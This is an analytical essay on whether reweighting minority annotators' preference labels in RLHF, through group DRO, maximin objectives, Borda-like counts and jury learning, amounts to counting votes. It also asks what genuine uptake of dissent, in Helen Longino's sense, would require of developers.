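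On preference data, the least favorable assignment can make groups appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose a 90% majority and a 10% minority both prefer A at a rate of 0.8, and the developer knows the group of one annotator in ten. The least favorable assignment fills the rest of the minority with people who chose B. For a group-blind model, worst-off DRO then returns 0.5, whereas group DRO with the true memberships would return 0.8.

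Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, replace missing memberships with probabilities. A classifier trained on a small labeled sample estimates $Q_{iu}$, the probability that example $i$ belongs to group $u$. The objective is then

$$\min_\theta\; \max_u \left(\frac{1}{\tilde n_u}\sum_i Q_{iu}\,\ell_i(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_u}}\right), \qquad \tilde n_u = \sum_i Q_{iu}.$$

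An example with a 70% chance of being in one group counts as 0.7 of an example there and 0.3 elsewhere. Sagawa and colleagues introduced the last term, which adjusts for group size.

With group labels only on the validation set, this method scored 91.0% on the worst group in Waterbirds and 90.0% in CelebA. Group DRO with all the group labels scored 90.7% and 88.7%. Given the variation between runs, the two methods are about equal on these datasets. This method had a clearer advantage on a dataset of online comments, where it scored 73.6% against 69.1%. When Ghosal and Li kept the same classifier but assigned each Waterbirds picture entirely to its most likely group instead of using probabilities, the worst-group score fell to 88.0%.

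But the groups in these tests are easy to guess, since each photograph's background is visible. A preference label reveals much less about the person who gave it. If the classifier has no information and assigns everyone the same probabilities, each group's weighted loss equals the overall mean, and the method reduces to average-loss training. In the same situation, Worst-off DRO trains for the worst-case group assignment. Lokhande and colleagues also object to guessing people's groups on ethical grounds, because it can misidentify them or reveal what they chose to keep private.

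Both methods need a list of possible groups, so neither helps a dissenter whose group is missing from it. Several other methods don't need the list during training. Just Train Twice (2021), for example, trains one model briefly, then trains a second with more weight on the examples that the first got wrong. In the comparison by Ghosal and Li, it scored 86.7% on the worst group in Waterbirds, but like the other methods compared, it had access to a validation set with group labels. On preference data, it would upweight careless labels along with sincere dissent.

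*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) does not use groups. It treats the estimated chance that one response is preferred to another as uncertain and trains for the worst case within a set of possible preferences. A dissenter benefits only if that set is wide enough to include their view.

### A group of one

If every annotator is treated as a separate group, nobody can be outvoted within a group, and a worst-group objective minimises the loss of whichever annotator has the highest loss.

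When each annotator is treated as a separate group, worst-group training usually gives the most weight to the least predictable annotator, not the one who disagrees most. If the model receives each annotator's identity and can answer differently for each, it soon learns to predict someone who always picks B against everyone else. The loss on that person's labels falls towards zero, and the weight shifts to other annotators. Someone who is torn, inconsistent or careless keeps a high loss however long training lasts, so the weight ends up on that person's labels.

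In a group-blind model, one annotator who labels at random is enough to hold the output at 0.5. Even sincere annotators can have this effect if they give few labels. If 10,000 people each label ten pairs and choose A over B with probability 0.8 each time, about 64 of them will pick B at least six times. These chance results average out in a large group, but not when each annotator is treated as a separate group.

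Removing the unreliable annotators first would be difficult because there may be no clear line between them and the rest. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random ratings. Most people were more consistent than chance, but their scores formed a continuous spread instead of separating into good and bad annotators. A worst-case objective over individuals responds to the least consistent people in that spread.

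*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates the correct labels and each annotator's reliability together, then scales the training updates by the reliability scores. This should limit the influence of careless annotators, but a lone dissenter may look unreliable too if the estimated correct labels mostly follow the majority. The scores also require a record of who gave each label. One of the two datasets, HelpSteer2, has no such record, so the researchers used each annotation's position in the list instead. The same position may belong to different people on different items.

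## Is a reweighted loss still a count, and by which voting rule?

A reweighted loss is still a count, because an annotation can affect the trained model only through which response it favors and how much it weighs. The annotator's reason has no effect. Choosing the weights therefore means choosing a voting rule. Fixed weights give a weighted Borda count, which scores each response by its wins against all the others. Worst-group objectives follow the egalitarian or maximin rule, which judges an outcome by how the worst-off group fares.

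### Why reweighting is counting

Each annotation enters the objective as a prompt, two responses, a label and a group. Suppose group $u$ gives $n_{iu}$ labels on pair $i$, of which $a_{iu}$ favor response A, and $N_u$ labels in total. If a group-blind model gives A a probability of $p_i$, the weighted loss is

$$\sum_u \frac{q_u}{N_u}\sum_i \Big[-a_{iu}\log p_i - (n_{iu}-a_{iu})\log(1-p_i)\Big].$$

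The labels appear in this formula only as totals. A worst-group objective takes the highest of the groups' losses instead of their weighted sum, but it uses the same totals. If the model can choose each $p_i$ freely, fixed weights lead it to

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_u (q_u/N_u)\,a_{iu}}{\sum_u (q_u/N_u)\,n_{iu}},$$

which is the weighted number of labels for A divided by the weighted number of all labels. Chakraborty and colleagues describe even the groups' ordinary shares of the data as measuring each group's relative importance. On that reading, average-loss training is already a weighted count, and reweighting only changes the numbers.

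Suppose two annotators in the same group reject the same answer about a protest, one because she thinks it is too sympathetic to the protesters and the other because he thinks it is too hostile. A rewrite that satisfied one would annoy the other, yet their labels have the same effect on training. If every annotator's reasons changed but the labels stayed the same, the trained model would be the same.

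Group DRO is still a weighted count when the loss is convex, even though it finds the weights during training instead of having them set in advance. Sagawa and colleagues proved that its solution in this case also minimises some fixed weighted loss. Ramesh and colleagues prove something similar for GR-DPO when the developer trains only the last layer and the starting model treats all responses alike. The minimax game between the model and the group weights then has an equilibrium, at which the model minimises the loss under those weights. In the running example, anyone who knew the final weights could reproduce the result by counting each minority label twelve times.

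### Objections to the argument

Group DRO's weights could be said to respond to dissent, because a group's weight depends on its cumulative loss and training therefore concentrates on groups that the model has served badly so far. An ordinary vote does not respond this way, but some election methods do. In 1895 the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed one for electing several candidates in turn. A ballot counts half as much once a candidate its voter supports has won, and a third as much after two have won. The weights depend on how well each voter has done so far, but the method is still a count. Group DRO's weights also stop adjusting once the groups' losses are equal. In the running example that happens at 0.5, when four in five minority labels still favor B and nobody has looked into the reason.

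The objection from generalization is stronger. A network does more than add up labels, because it also applies the patterns it finds in them to prompts that no annotator saw. If minority annotators keep rejecting answers with tables, the model may learn to avoid tables everywhere, which looks a lot like understanding their complaint.

But the model learns whatever fits the labels, and several reasons may fit them equally well. Suppose that in every pair the answer with the table is also the longer one, and that a linear reward model has one parameter for tables and one for length, both starting at zero. When the model is trained on the minority's labels, each label pushes both parameters down by the same amount, so they always have the same value, $-a$. On a new prompt, a long answer without a table and a short answer with one therefore get the same reward, $-a$. A higher weight makes $a$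 grow faster but never shows whether the minority dislikes tables or length, which the annotators could have explained in one sentence.

More varied comparisons would help distinguish reasons that lead to different choices. A language model may also have read that screen readers handle tables badly, and so generalize much like someone who knew the reason. The argument is weakest here. Even so, the model's knowledge of possible reasons comes from its earlier training, and it would generalize in the same way if these annotators had rejected the tables for some other reason. The pattern also doesn't show whether the reason is a good one. If the minority rejects an answer because it contains a factual mistake, the right response is to correct the mistake for everyone, but if the minority is wrong about the fact, giving its feedback more weight makes the model worse.

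Group-conditioned models raise a different difficulty, because they seem to preserve the minority's view intact. The model can output 0.9 for the majority and 0.2 for the minority, so neither group outvotes the other. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example in which the benefit is large. Two equally common types of user prefer opposite responses, and each gets a utility of 1 from the preferred response and 0 from the other. Any policy that treats everyone alike has an average utility of 1/2, but a policy that conditions on type can reach 1.

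Conditioning the model on group is still counting, with a separate tally for each group, and dissenters within a group can still lose. Separate tallies may be enough for many preferences, such as answer length. They fail when the dissent concerns what the model tells other people. For example, members of a group who object to a hateful joke about them want the model to stop telling it to other people too, but a group-conditioned model can satisfy their labels perfectly and still tell the joke to everyone else.

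### What changes when training is not convex

The claim that group DRO always amounts to choosing a tally is weaker for neural networks, because one step of the argument fails when training is not convex. In the two-point example by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO finds a compromise that no fixed weights would select. A developer may therefore be unable to describe the trained model by saying that each minority label counted twelve times, or any other number of times.

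The more basic claim holds even if the loss is not convex, because the labels still enter it as totals for each pair and group. A network's final parameters also depend on its random starting point and the order of the examples, so two runs on the same totals can produce different models. These differences do not reflect the annotators' reasons for their labels.

### Fixed weights and the Borda count

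With two responses, a loss with fixed weights amounts to a weighted majority vote on which response gets the higher reward. With more than two, the rule is the Borda count, in which each voter gives a response one point for every other response they rank below it.

To see this, suppose each group compares every pair of responses equally often, and let $P(a \succ b)$ be the weighted share of labels that prefer $a$ to $b$. Give each response its own reward $r_a$ and set the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to $r_a$ to zero. The result is

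$$\sum_{b\neq a} P(a \succ b) = \sum_{b \neq a}\sigma(r_a - r_b).$$

The left side is the weighted Borda score of response $a$. Adding $\sigma(0) = 1/2$ to the right side gives $\sum_b \sigma(r_a - r_b)$, summed over all responses. This sum is the same increasing function of $r_a$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score has a higher reward.

The Borda count can depart from majority rule. Suppose 55% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A scores $0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10$ and B scores $0.45 + 1 = 1.45$, so B earns the highest reward even though most annotators prefer A to B. The second group needs just over a third of the total weight to put B first. If it supplied 10% of the labels, each of its labels would have to count more than 4.5 times as much as one from the first group. Without response C, the second group would need more than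 half of the total weight, and each of its labels would have to count more than nine times as much. The effect of a weight therefore also depends on which other responses the developer included.

### Maximin and its near-veto

Chakraborty and colleagues take the objective of MaxMin-RLHF from the egalitarian rule, citing the economist Amartya Sen. Under this rule, a society chooses the option that gives its worst-off member the highest utility. Philosophers often associate the idea with John Rawls. Group DRO follows the same rule if one treats a group's negative loss as its utility. Both methods apply the rule to groups instead of individuals.

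For a single preference pair and a group-blind model, the earlier results on group DRO reduce to one formula:

$$p = \text{median}\left(\min_u p_u,\; \max_u p_u,\; \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If one group leans towards A and another leans towards B, the output is one half, so a group of any size can block a lean in either direction. This is only a near-veto, because a group can stop the model from favoring A without getting it to favor B.

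An advantage of the formula over fixed weights is that a group can't gain by exaggerating its preferences on a single pair. With equal group weights, the output in the running example is 0.55. If the minority's annotators chose B every time instead of four times in five, it would fall to 0.45, closer to their true rate of 0.2. Under group DRO, the same change would leave the output at 0.50, and labeling more in favor of A could only move it away from 0.2. But when one weight per group covers many prompts, a group can gain slightly by overstating some of its preferences.

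Group DRO also doesn't account for group size, so the minority's influence depends on whether the developer lists it as a group. Under equal weighting, it also depends on how the developer divides the majority. If the developer splits the majority into nine groups with identical preferences, the minority's weight falls from one half to one tenth and the output moves back from 0.55 to 0.83. The split doesn't affect group DRO, because duplicate groups don't change the maximum loss. But under group DRO, any new group with opposing preferences gains a near-veto, however small the group is.

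Maximin also ignores everyone except the worst-off. If one option gives the worst-off group a utility of 0.50 and all others 0.51, and another gives the worst-off group 0.49 and all others 0.95, maximin selects the first. Leximin, a refinement, compares the second-worst group when the worst-off groups are tied, then the third-worst, and so on. It would not change this choice, but it would settle some cases that group DRO doesn't. For instance, in a fully flexible group-conditioned model, the majority's output can lie anywhere between about 0.64 and 0.99 without affecting the worst-group loss. Leximin would select 0.9, the majority's actual rate.

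### What a common scale requires

Finding the worst-off group requires comparing levels of utility across groups. Learned rewards do not allow this comparison, because the Bradley-Terry model fixes a group's rewards only up to a constant. In the earlier example, MaxMin-RLHF produced three different policies from the same labels when only the constants changed. Assuming linear rewards, as Mukherjee and colleagues do, does not by itself solve the problem.

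Adding a constant $c_u$ to the rewards of each group $u$ changes the weighted average reward by $\sum_u q_u c_u$, which is the same for every policy and so doesn't affect which policy is best. But the constants can change which group has the minimum reward. The egalitarian rule, which maximises the minimum utility, therefore needs more information than the utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum or average of utilities.

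Averaging the groups' rewards still requires a common unit. In the Bradley-Terry model, that unit measures how consistently people choose, so a reward gap of 1 means they pick the higher-reward response about 73% of the time. A group that prefers A at a rate of 0.9 has a gap of 2.20. If half of its labels were random clicks, its rate would be 0.7 and its gap only 0.85, although its members would care just as much. In the running example, the average of the two groups' rewards favors A by 0.41 even with equal weights because the majority is more consistent than the minority, though nobody has measured which group cares more.

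A developer can choose a convention, such as measuring each group's reward as an improvement over the starting model, but this one protects the status quo. If two groups have opposite preferences between A and B, any shift from the starting model towards either response leaves one group worse off. The lowest improvement is then highest when nothing changes, so maximin selects the starting model, even if that model already returns A 80% of the time.

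Group DRO compares the losses of different groups. Loss has a natural zero, reached when the model gives every recorded label a probability of 1, so the comparison is well defined. But loss measures how predictable the labels are, which is a poor substitute for how much the outcome matters to the people who gave them.

### Between the average and the worst group

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that a worst-group objective may be too cautious and lower average performance. They propose a mixture of the two objectives. Let $\mu_u$ be fixed group weights that sum to 1 and $\chi$ a number between 0 and 1. Training then minimises

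$$(1-\chi)\sum_u \mu_u L_u(\theta) + \chi \max_u L_u(\theta).$$

Equivalently, the weight of group $u$ can range from $(1-\chi)\mu_u$ to $(1-\chi)\mu_u + \chi$. When $\chi < 1$, no group's weight can fall to zero, whereas under plain group DRO it can.

The table applies the formula to the running example, with $\mu_u$ equal to each group's share of the data.

| $\chi$ | Minority's total weight | One minority label counts as | $p$ | Majority loss | Minority loss | Population loss |
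|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.345 | 1.455 | 0.456 |
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 2.1 | 0.77 | 0.384 | 1.218 | 0.468 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 4.3 | 0.67 | 0.469 | 0.972 | 0.519 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 11 | 0.52 | 0.670 | 0.712 | 0.674 |
| 0.53 or more | 0.57 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The first increases in weight raise the population's loss only slightly, because that loss is flat near its minimum. Raising $\chi$ from 0 to 0.25 lowers the minority's loss by 0.48 and raises the population's by 0.06. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.50 lowers the minority's loss by only another 0.26 and raises the population's by another 0.15. A developer who wants to help a minority without giving it a near-veto could reasonably stop somewhere in the first half of the table.

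A $\chi$ of 0.53 already gives the full group DRO answer here, though it may look like an even compromise. If $\mu_u$ is the same for both groups, a $\chi$ of one seventh is enough to give that answer. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work, but more research alone probably can't settle it, because choosing $\chi$ means deciding how much the majority should give up.

*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) uses a penalty instead of a mixture. Its objective uses the least favorable group weights but penalizes them for moving away from equality. A large penalty gives equal group weights and a small one gives group DRO. In the running example, changing the penalty would move the result between 0.55 and 0.50.

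### Welfare is not training loss

A group's training loss can fall a lot while the answers its members receive barely change. In the running example, equal group weights cut the minority's loss from 1.455 to 0.758. With the policy settings used earlier ($\beta = 0.1$ and even starting odds), this raises the share of responses that are B from almost zero to about 12%. Group DRO lowers the loss slightly more, to 0.693, and raises that share to 50%. If minority members get a utility of 1 from B and 0 from A, about three-quarters of their benefit comes from the small drop in loss between equal weights and group DRO.

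Brodkey and colleagues make a related criticism of GR-DPO, that minimising the highest loss does not account for how close each group is to its own best result. Excess loss is meant to correct the same weakness.

They aim instead at welfare, the average utility that a group's members get from the responses they receive. They measure distortion, which for each group is the welfare of the best fixed policy, one that treats all members alike, divided by the welfare of the learned policy. A distortion of 1 means the learned policy does as well as that benchmark, and 2 means it achieves half as much welfare. Each group has its own benchmark, so the measure does not require comparing welfare across groups.

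Their algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), learns from one comparison per user and is given each user's group memberships. A user can belong to several groups, such as women, parents and people over 60. The algorithm keeps a separate policy and weight for each group, and serves each user a mixture of their groups' policies. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough data, no fixed policy can beat the result by a noticeable margin in comparisons judged by any listed group.

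They then convert this result about comparisons into one about welfare. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that everyone follows a Bradley-Terry model with the same $\beta$, which here measures how reliably people choose the response they like better. For two utilities $v$ and $w$, the chance of winning minus the chance of losing satisfies

$$2\sigma\big(\beta(v-w)\big) - 1 \;\le\; 2\beta\left(\frac{v}{4} - \ell w\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta) - 1/2}{\beta}.$$

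The left side is a comparison result, and the right side is linear in the two utilities, so one can average it over a group. Let $v$ be the utility of the learned policy's response and $w$ that of the best fixed policy's. If the best fixed policy wins by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, then

$$\text{welfare} \;\ge\; 4\ell \times \text{best fixed welfare} - \frac{2\varepsilon}{\beta}.$$

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the guaranteed distortion approaches $1/(4\ell)$. This is 1.08 for $\beta = 1$, 2.07 for $\beta = 4$ and about 5 for $\beta = 10$. The guarantee weakens as people become more reliable, because someone who always picks the better response gives no sign of how much better it is. When group membership reveals nothing about preferences, no algorithm that gets one comparison per user can guarantee lower distortion. If members of a group share a favorite response and the policy is allowed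 to return it every time, the distortion approaches 1.

The guarantee needs a lot of data. In one experiment, Brodkey and colleagues used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. For a group with a tenth of the training respondents, their formula bounds $\varepsilon$ at about 3.2 with 95% confidence, which is uninformative because a margin cannot exceed 1. The algorithm did much better in practice than the theory guarantees. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-off group in that experiment and in another, where Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue.

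| Policy | Coffee | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning, one policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Nash learning selects a policy that no other policy beats on average across the population. In the coffee experiment, both methods that ignored groups served the worst-off group less well than picking at random, so the improvement came from using group information. The experiments did not include GR-DPO or MaxMin-RLHF, so they do not show whether GLHF beats worst-group training. Brodkey and colleagues also chose the coffee groups by judgment after some exposure to the data, and each experiment used a few fixed options rather than a language model's open-ended answers.

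Their proof that no algorithm can do better uses a case where the voting rules also disagree. With $\beta = 4$, suppose 17% of people get a utility of 1 from response A and nothing from B, while the other 83% get 0.1 from B and nothing from A. The first group chooses A 98% of the time and the second about 40% of the time, so the pooled labels split evenly, even though A gives an average utility of 0.17 and B only 0.083. If the dataset records the two groups, a developer can fit a reward model to each and average the rewards by group size, which correctly favors A. Maximin would return A only 9% of the time, even with perfect knowledge of everyone's utilities, because it equalizes the two groups' expected utilities and the larger group can get at most 0.1. The averaging method works only if consistent choices reflect strong preferences. If the 83% cared as much as the first group but chose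 carelessly, their labels could look the same and B would be the better response.

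## What would uptake require that weights do not supply?

Uptake would require someone to find out why annotators dissent, judge their reasons by a standard that the annotators can see and challenge, and then change something or explain why not. Weighting does none of this, because the loss does not include the annotators' reasons. It does partly meet one condition of fair criticism, that a view should not lose merely because few people hold it.

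### Longino's norms

The idea of uptake comes from the philosophy of science. Data alone never settle a theory, because scientists need background assumptions to decide what the data are evidence for. The philosopher Helen Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), argues that criticism from people with other points of view is what stops these assumptions from being personal preferences. She lists four features that a community needs if its criticism is to have this effect:

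1. **Venues.** The community has publicly recognized forums for criticizing evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
2. **Uptake.** The community does more than tolerate dissent. Its beliefs change over time in response to criticism.
3. **Public standards.** Critics can appeal to recognized standards, and people can also criticize and change the standards.
4. **Equality of intellectual authority.** Consensus does not come from political or economic power, or from excluding dissenters.

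Longino later called the fourth norm "tempered equality". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), every perspective starts with a claim to contribute, but people can lose equal standing if they don't engage with or respond to criticism.

A community can meet Longino's uptake norm while rejecting any particular criticism, because the norm concerns the community's beliefs over time. Suppose some annotators object to tables because their screen readers handle them badly. The developer tests several screen readers, finds that they handle tables with proper headers well, adds the headers, keeps the tables and tells the annotators why. This counts as uptake even though the annotators did not get the answers they voted for. If the developer instead counts their labels twelve times and the tables disappear, the annotators get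 the result they wanted without uptake.

### The norms in a training pipeline

A form with two buttons gives annotators no way to object that the instructions are wrong or that both answers are bad. Coyne quotes the InstructGPT researchers, who wrote the labeling instructions and answered annotators' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. As described, the chat room let the researchers correct the annotators. It would be a venue in Longino's sense if annotators could also use it to get the instructions corrected.

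A published weight is a kind of public standard. If a developer announces that each minority label counts nine times, outsiders can ask why it chose nine. But under Longino's standards, a community has to answer only the criticisms that bear on its goals. A group weight applies equally whether an annotator rejects an answer for a dangerous error or because they dislike its greeting.

Weights come closest to serving Longino's norm of equality. They keep group size alone from deciding the outcome, and they can offset recruitment that brought in few members of a group. But Longino's norm entitles people to a hearing, and she does not think everyone should have equal authority on every matter. This limit on equality also conflicts with group DRO. In the kind of community she describes, someone who clicks at random and ignores every question about it would lose standing, whereas group DRO can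 give a group of such annotators nearly all the weight.

Some critics think Longino's norms are too neutral about what dissenters believe. Hicks, in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, discusses the objection that Longino's account seems to require communities to cultivate racist and sexist scientists. The usual reply is that such scientists do not respond to criticism and so fail the uptake norm. Hicks thinks this reply misses the point, because their odious moral views are reason enough to marginalize them. Group weights have a worse version of this problem. If a group of annotators consistently prefers racist jokes, group DRO gives it a near-veto over a model that avoids them. A developer who practices uptake can at least reject the preference and say that it is racist.

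Longino was writing about inquiry, in which people can be mistaken. Many labels record only a preference for short answers or a friendly tone. It is less clear that annotators are owed a reply to these, and the answer depends on what they are there to do.

### When does a minority deserve more weight?

Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence, or hold authority to decide how the system should behave. Each role implies a different answer to how minority feedback should be weighted.

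If annotators extend the designers' judgment, the designers can overrule them whenever they disagree, and Coyne thinks weighting by group is unlikely to be appropriate. A minority's labels should count for more only if its members predict the designers' judgments better than others do. The exception is when the designers aim to track something else, such as what the community finds harmful, in which case the reasoning about evidence applies.

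Evidence about facts justifies more weight for people who are more often right. Coyne cites standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular social position can often foresee harms that outsiders miss. Suppose annotators judge independently whether a post threatens a minority, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Minority annotators are right 90% of the time and the others 60%. The strength of the evidence from one label is the logarithm of its odds of being right:

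$$\log\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2.20, \qquad \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41.$$

Each minority label therefore deserves about 5.4 times the weight of another label, so one minority annotator should prevail when the others vote seven to two against that annotator's label. This weight doesn't depend on the group's size or loss. On an arithmetic question, the same people might deserve no extra weight. An explanation can also be more useful than any weight, because an annotator who points out a wrong dosage gives the developer something to check.

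Evidence about a community's opinions works like a poll. As noted earlier for importance weights, extra weight is right only to correct for having too few members of a group in the sample.

Annotators who hold authority resemble a small legislature. Coyne suggests that to have this authority, they must be a random or representative sample of the population, and the designers probably have to consent to be bound by them. Majority rule is then the usual starting point, particularly when people vote on many issues and so have other chances to be on the winning side. A group that loses on nearly every issue lacks those chances, which seems the best argument under this model for giving it more weight. Coyne says that the choice of rule needs further moral argument. However, the annotators' authority comes from representing the population, and a body in which a tenth of the people hold half the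 votes represents it less well.

These differences are a reason not to use a single weight per group for all prompts, as GR-DPO does. Coyne recommends separate pipelines for separate qualities. For example, designers would decide matters of style, and representative annotators would decide whether a model should take sides in political controversies. Developers also risk what Coyne calls "responsibility laundering", which is claiming to defer to annotators while keeping most of the control. A developer could be accused of this if it advertises that minority voices count nine times but chose the groups, the questions and the weight itself.

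### Dissent that never reaches the dataset

Annotators may hide their disagreement before there is any loss to reweight. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation from seven conferences. They cite research in which annotators often reported that requesters frowned on subjective answers, and that departing from instructions led to rejected payments and platform-wide penalties. They conclude that requesters manufacture consensus by refusing to pay for dissent. These reports are good evidence of pressure to conform, but they do not show how many labels it changes.

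Even moderate pressure could make reweighting fail. Suppose only 20% of the minority in the running example prefers A, but half of those who prefer B choose A to protect their pay. The group's recorded rate of choosing A becomes $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. Equal group weights then give 0.75, and group DRO gives 0.6. Putting all the weight on the minority's labels also gives 0.6, so no choice of weights produces a model that favors B, even though 80% of the minority prefers it.

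Screening can remove dissenters altogether. According to Coyne, the InstructGPT researchers used a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with their own judgments when choosing annotators. A candidate who agrees with the designers on 90% of ordinary test items, but on only 20% of items where the candidate's community sees things differently, will on average fall below that cutoff once such items make up more than about 21% of the test. This screening makes sense if annotators stand in for the designers, but a developer who later gives minority labels more weight is then upweighting the minority members who disagreed with the designers least. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, did not filter annotators by agreement in an early project on helpful and harmless assistants.

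Uptake also depends on which annotators a project recruits. In one study that Munir and colleagues describe, student annotators saw less aggression in tweets from vulnerable populations in Chicago than community members did. A project that hired only the students would have had none of the community members' disagreement to upweight.

### Written reasons and revised guidelines

The simplest addition to a label is a sentence explaining it. By itself, that sentence only records more of the dissent. Uptake depends on what the developer does with the explanation.

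*Reclaiming the Loop* (Munir, 2026) proposes rationale-aware aggregation, which would consider annotators' reasons when combining their labels, and a system that matches annotators to the content they judge. The aim is to preserve dissent that a vote would erase, but much depends on how a developer implements the proposal. According to Munir and colleagues' review, some existing methods use written justifications to separate real consensus from careless work. That would help with label noise, since a thoughtful explanation is some evidence that the annotator was paying attention. But if the explanation only determines how far to trust the label, the result is a better weight, and two equally careful annotators with opposite complaints would still have the same effect.

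A developer could instead sort the labels by reason and handle each kind differently, for example by checking every alleged factual error and letting a confirmed error override any number of preferences. This answers the dissent, but it also creates a new source of unfairness, because a system that relies on written explanations may favor people who write fluently in the language of the form.

Revising the guidelines goes further, because it can change everyone's labels. Weighting reduces the influence of the majority's labels but doesn't change anyone's mind. Suppose the revised guidelines explain why some users can't follow tables, and a third of the majority annotators who preferred A change their minds. The majority's rate falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and the pooled rate falls from 0.83 to 0.56. Equal group weights give almost the same rate, 0.55, but with the revised guidelines every label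 counts once and the annotators know why the result changed.

Reasons may also suggest an answer that nobody offered. In a comparison, annotators choose between two responses from a model, and the weights then determine how to divide the result between those responses. Someone who knows that the problem is a lack of headers can add them and satisfy both groups.

A developer can also revise guidelines to get rid of dissent, by telling annotators more precisely what to choose. Agreement will rise either way, so a higher agreement rate is not evidence of uptake. Some disagreement will remain however much people explain their views, because they can understand each other and still differ about what counts as harassment.

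Written principles have similar strengths and limits. Coyne describes Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative outside group chooses the principles that a language model then applies to responses. People can read and dispute such principles. Inverse Constitutional AI instead uses a language model to extract principles from annotations. If the annotations contain only choices, the extracted principles fit those choices but may not be the ones the annotators had in mind.

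### Jury learning

Jury learning replaces the hidden weights of an ordinary dataset with a jury that someone chooses openly. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, developed it for toxic comments, using 107,620 comments that 17,280 annotators had rated from 0 to 4, with five ratings per comment. It works in four steps:

1. Train a model to predict how each individual annotator would rate a new comment, from the text, the annotator's identity and the annotator's recorded groups.
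2. Have a moderator or developer fill twelve seats by describing the jurors, for example four Black women and eight people of any background.
3. Draw 100 juries that match the description and average the predicted ratings within each jury.
4. Take the median of the 100 averages as the verdict.

Choosing how many jury seats each group gets also sets the group's weight. In the running example, a jury with six seats for each group would have an average preference rate of 0.55, the same rate that equal group weights give. But the seats apply to predictions instead of training losses, so overfitting cannot cancel them as it cancels importance weights. The jury can also change with the topic, without retraining.

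The individual predictions were fairly accurate, missing annotators' real ratings by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives one answer for everyone. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given annotators' groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals.

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analyzed 16 of the results. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. On average, the juries reversed the standard classifier's toxic or non-toxic label on 13.6% of the comments. Some of these changes may not be due to who was on the jury, because the juries also relied on a different, more accurate model.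 Running juries with the dataset's original proportions would separate the two effects.

The moderators' explanations mixed two of Coyne's roles. Seven said they considered which groups had relevant experience or knowledge, which treats jurors as sources of evidence. Six mentioned marginalization or historical harm, which is closer to an argument about who should have authority. Coyne classifies jury learning under authority because Gordon and colleagues emphasize whose judgments count. GR-DPO is in the same category because Ramesh and colleagues defend it as a way to serve all groups equitably. Neither method clearly meets Coyne's conditions. In jury learning, the person who picks a jury need not choose a representative sample and can try another jury after seeing the verdict.

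Jury learning records much more about dissent than a group weight does. It shows who would probably disagree and how small a change in the jury would reverse the decision, but it does not answer the dissent. The jurors never see the new comment or speak to each other, and Gordon and colleagues say they did not try to reproduce a jury's deliberation. They also warn that a platform could use juries to avoid blame for its decisions, and they hold the organization that deploys the classifier responsible for those decisions. To guard against biased juror selection, they propose that organizations publish the jury's composition so that people can debate it. That debate would meet several of Longino's norms, but it would be about who sits on the jury, and the jurors' reasons for their ratings would still play no part.

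### Could the organization supply the uptake?

One reply is that we shouldn't expect uptake from a loss function, just as we don't expect a ballot box to consider arguments. On this view, the organization should consider the arguments, and training only has to alert it when a group's loss stays high.

This is a good use of group losses, and it needs far less data than reweighting. In the running example, average-loss training leaves the minority's loss 1.11 above the majority's. With 50 held-out minority labels, the standard error of the minority's loss would be about 0.09, so a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But the same 50 labels would be a poor basis for guiding the whole model's training. High loss can also come from careless labels or a model that is too weak, and a reviewer can find the cause by asking the annotators.

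Group DRO would remove this warning sign. It brings both losses to 0.693, which is 0.37 above the majority's minimum but only 0.19 above the minority's, so a reviewer comparing excess losses would conclude that the majority had the complaint. The developer should measure group losses on a model trained on the average loss, even if the released model is trained with weights. A group-conditioned model can also hide the problem, because a group's loss can be low even when its members object to what the model tells other people.

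An alarm is useful only if a reviewer can respond to it, which requires being able to reach the annotators and having the power to change the guidelines. The reviewer can't reach the annotators if the dataset has no identities or the contractors have left. Dissenters who belong to no recorded group won't raise any group's loss by much, so they need a way to complain directly. If these conditions hold, the reply succeeds, and Longino's norms support it because they apply to communities, not to the tools communities use.

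### Is fair influence enough?

Another reply is that annotators are owed only a fair say. Voters, for example, do not have to explain their ballots, and officials do not have to answer the losing side. Under the authority model, annotators can settle a dispute without claiming that their answer is correct. Asking for reasons also takes time, and the burden may fall mostly on minority annotators, who would have to keep explaining themselves or reveal a disability to justify disliking a table in a response.

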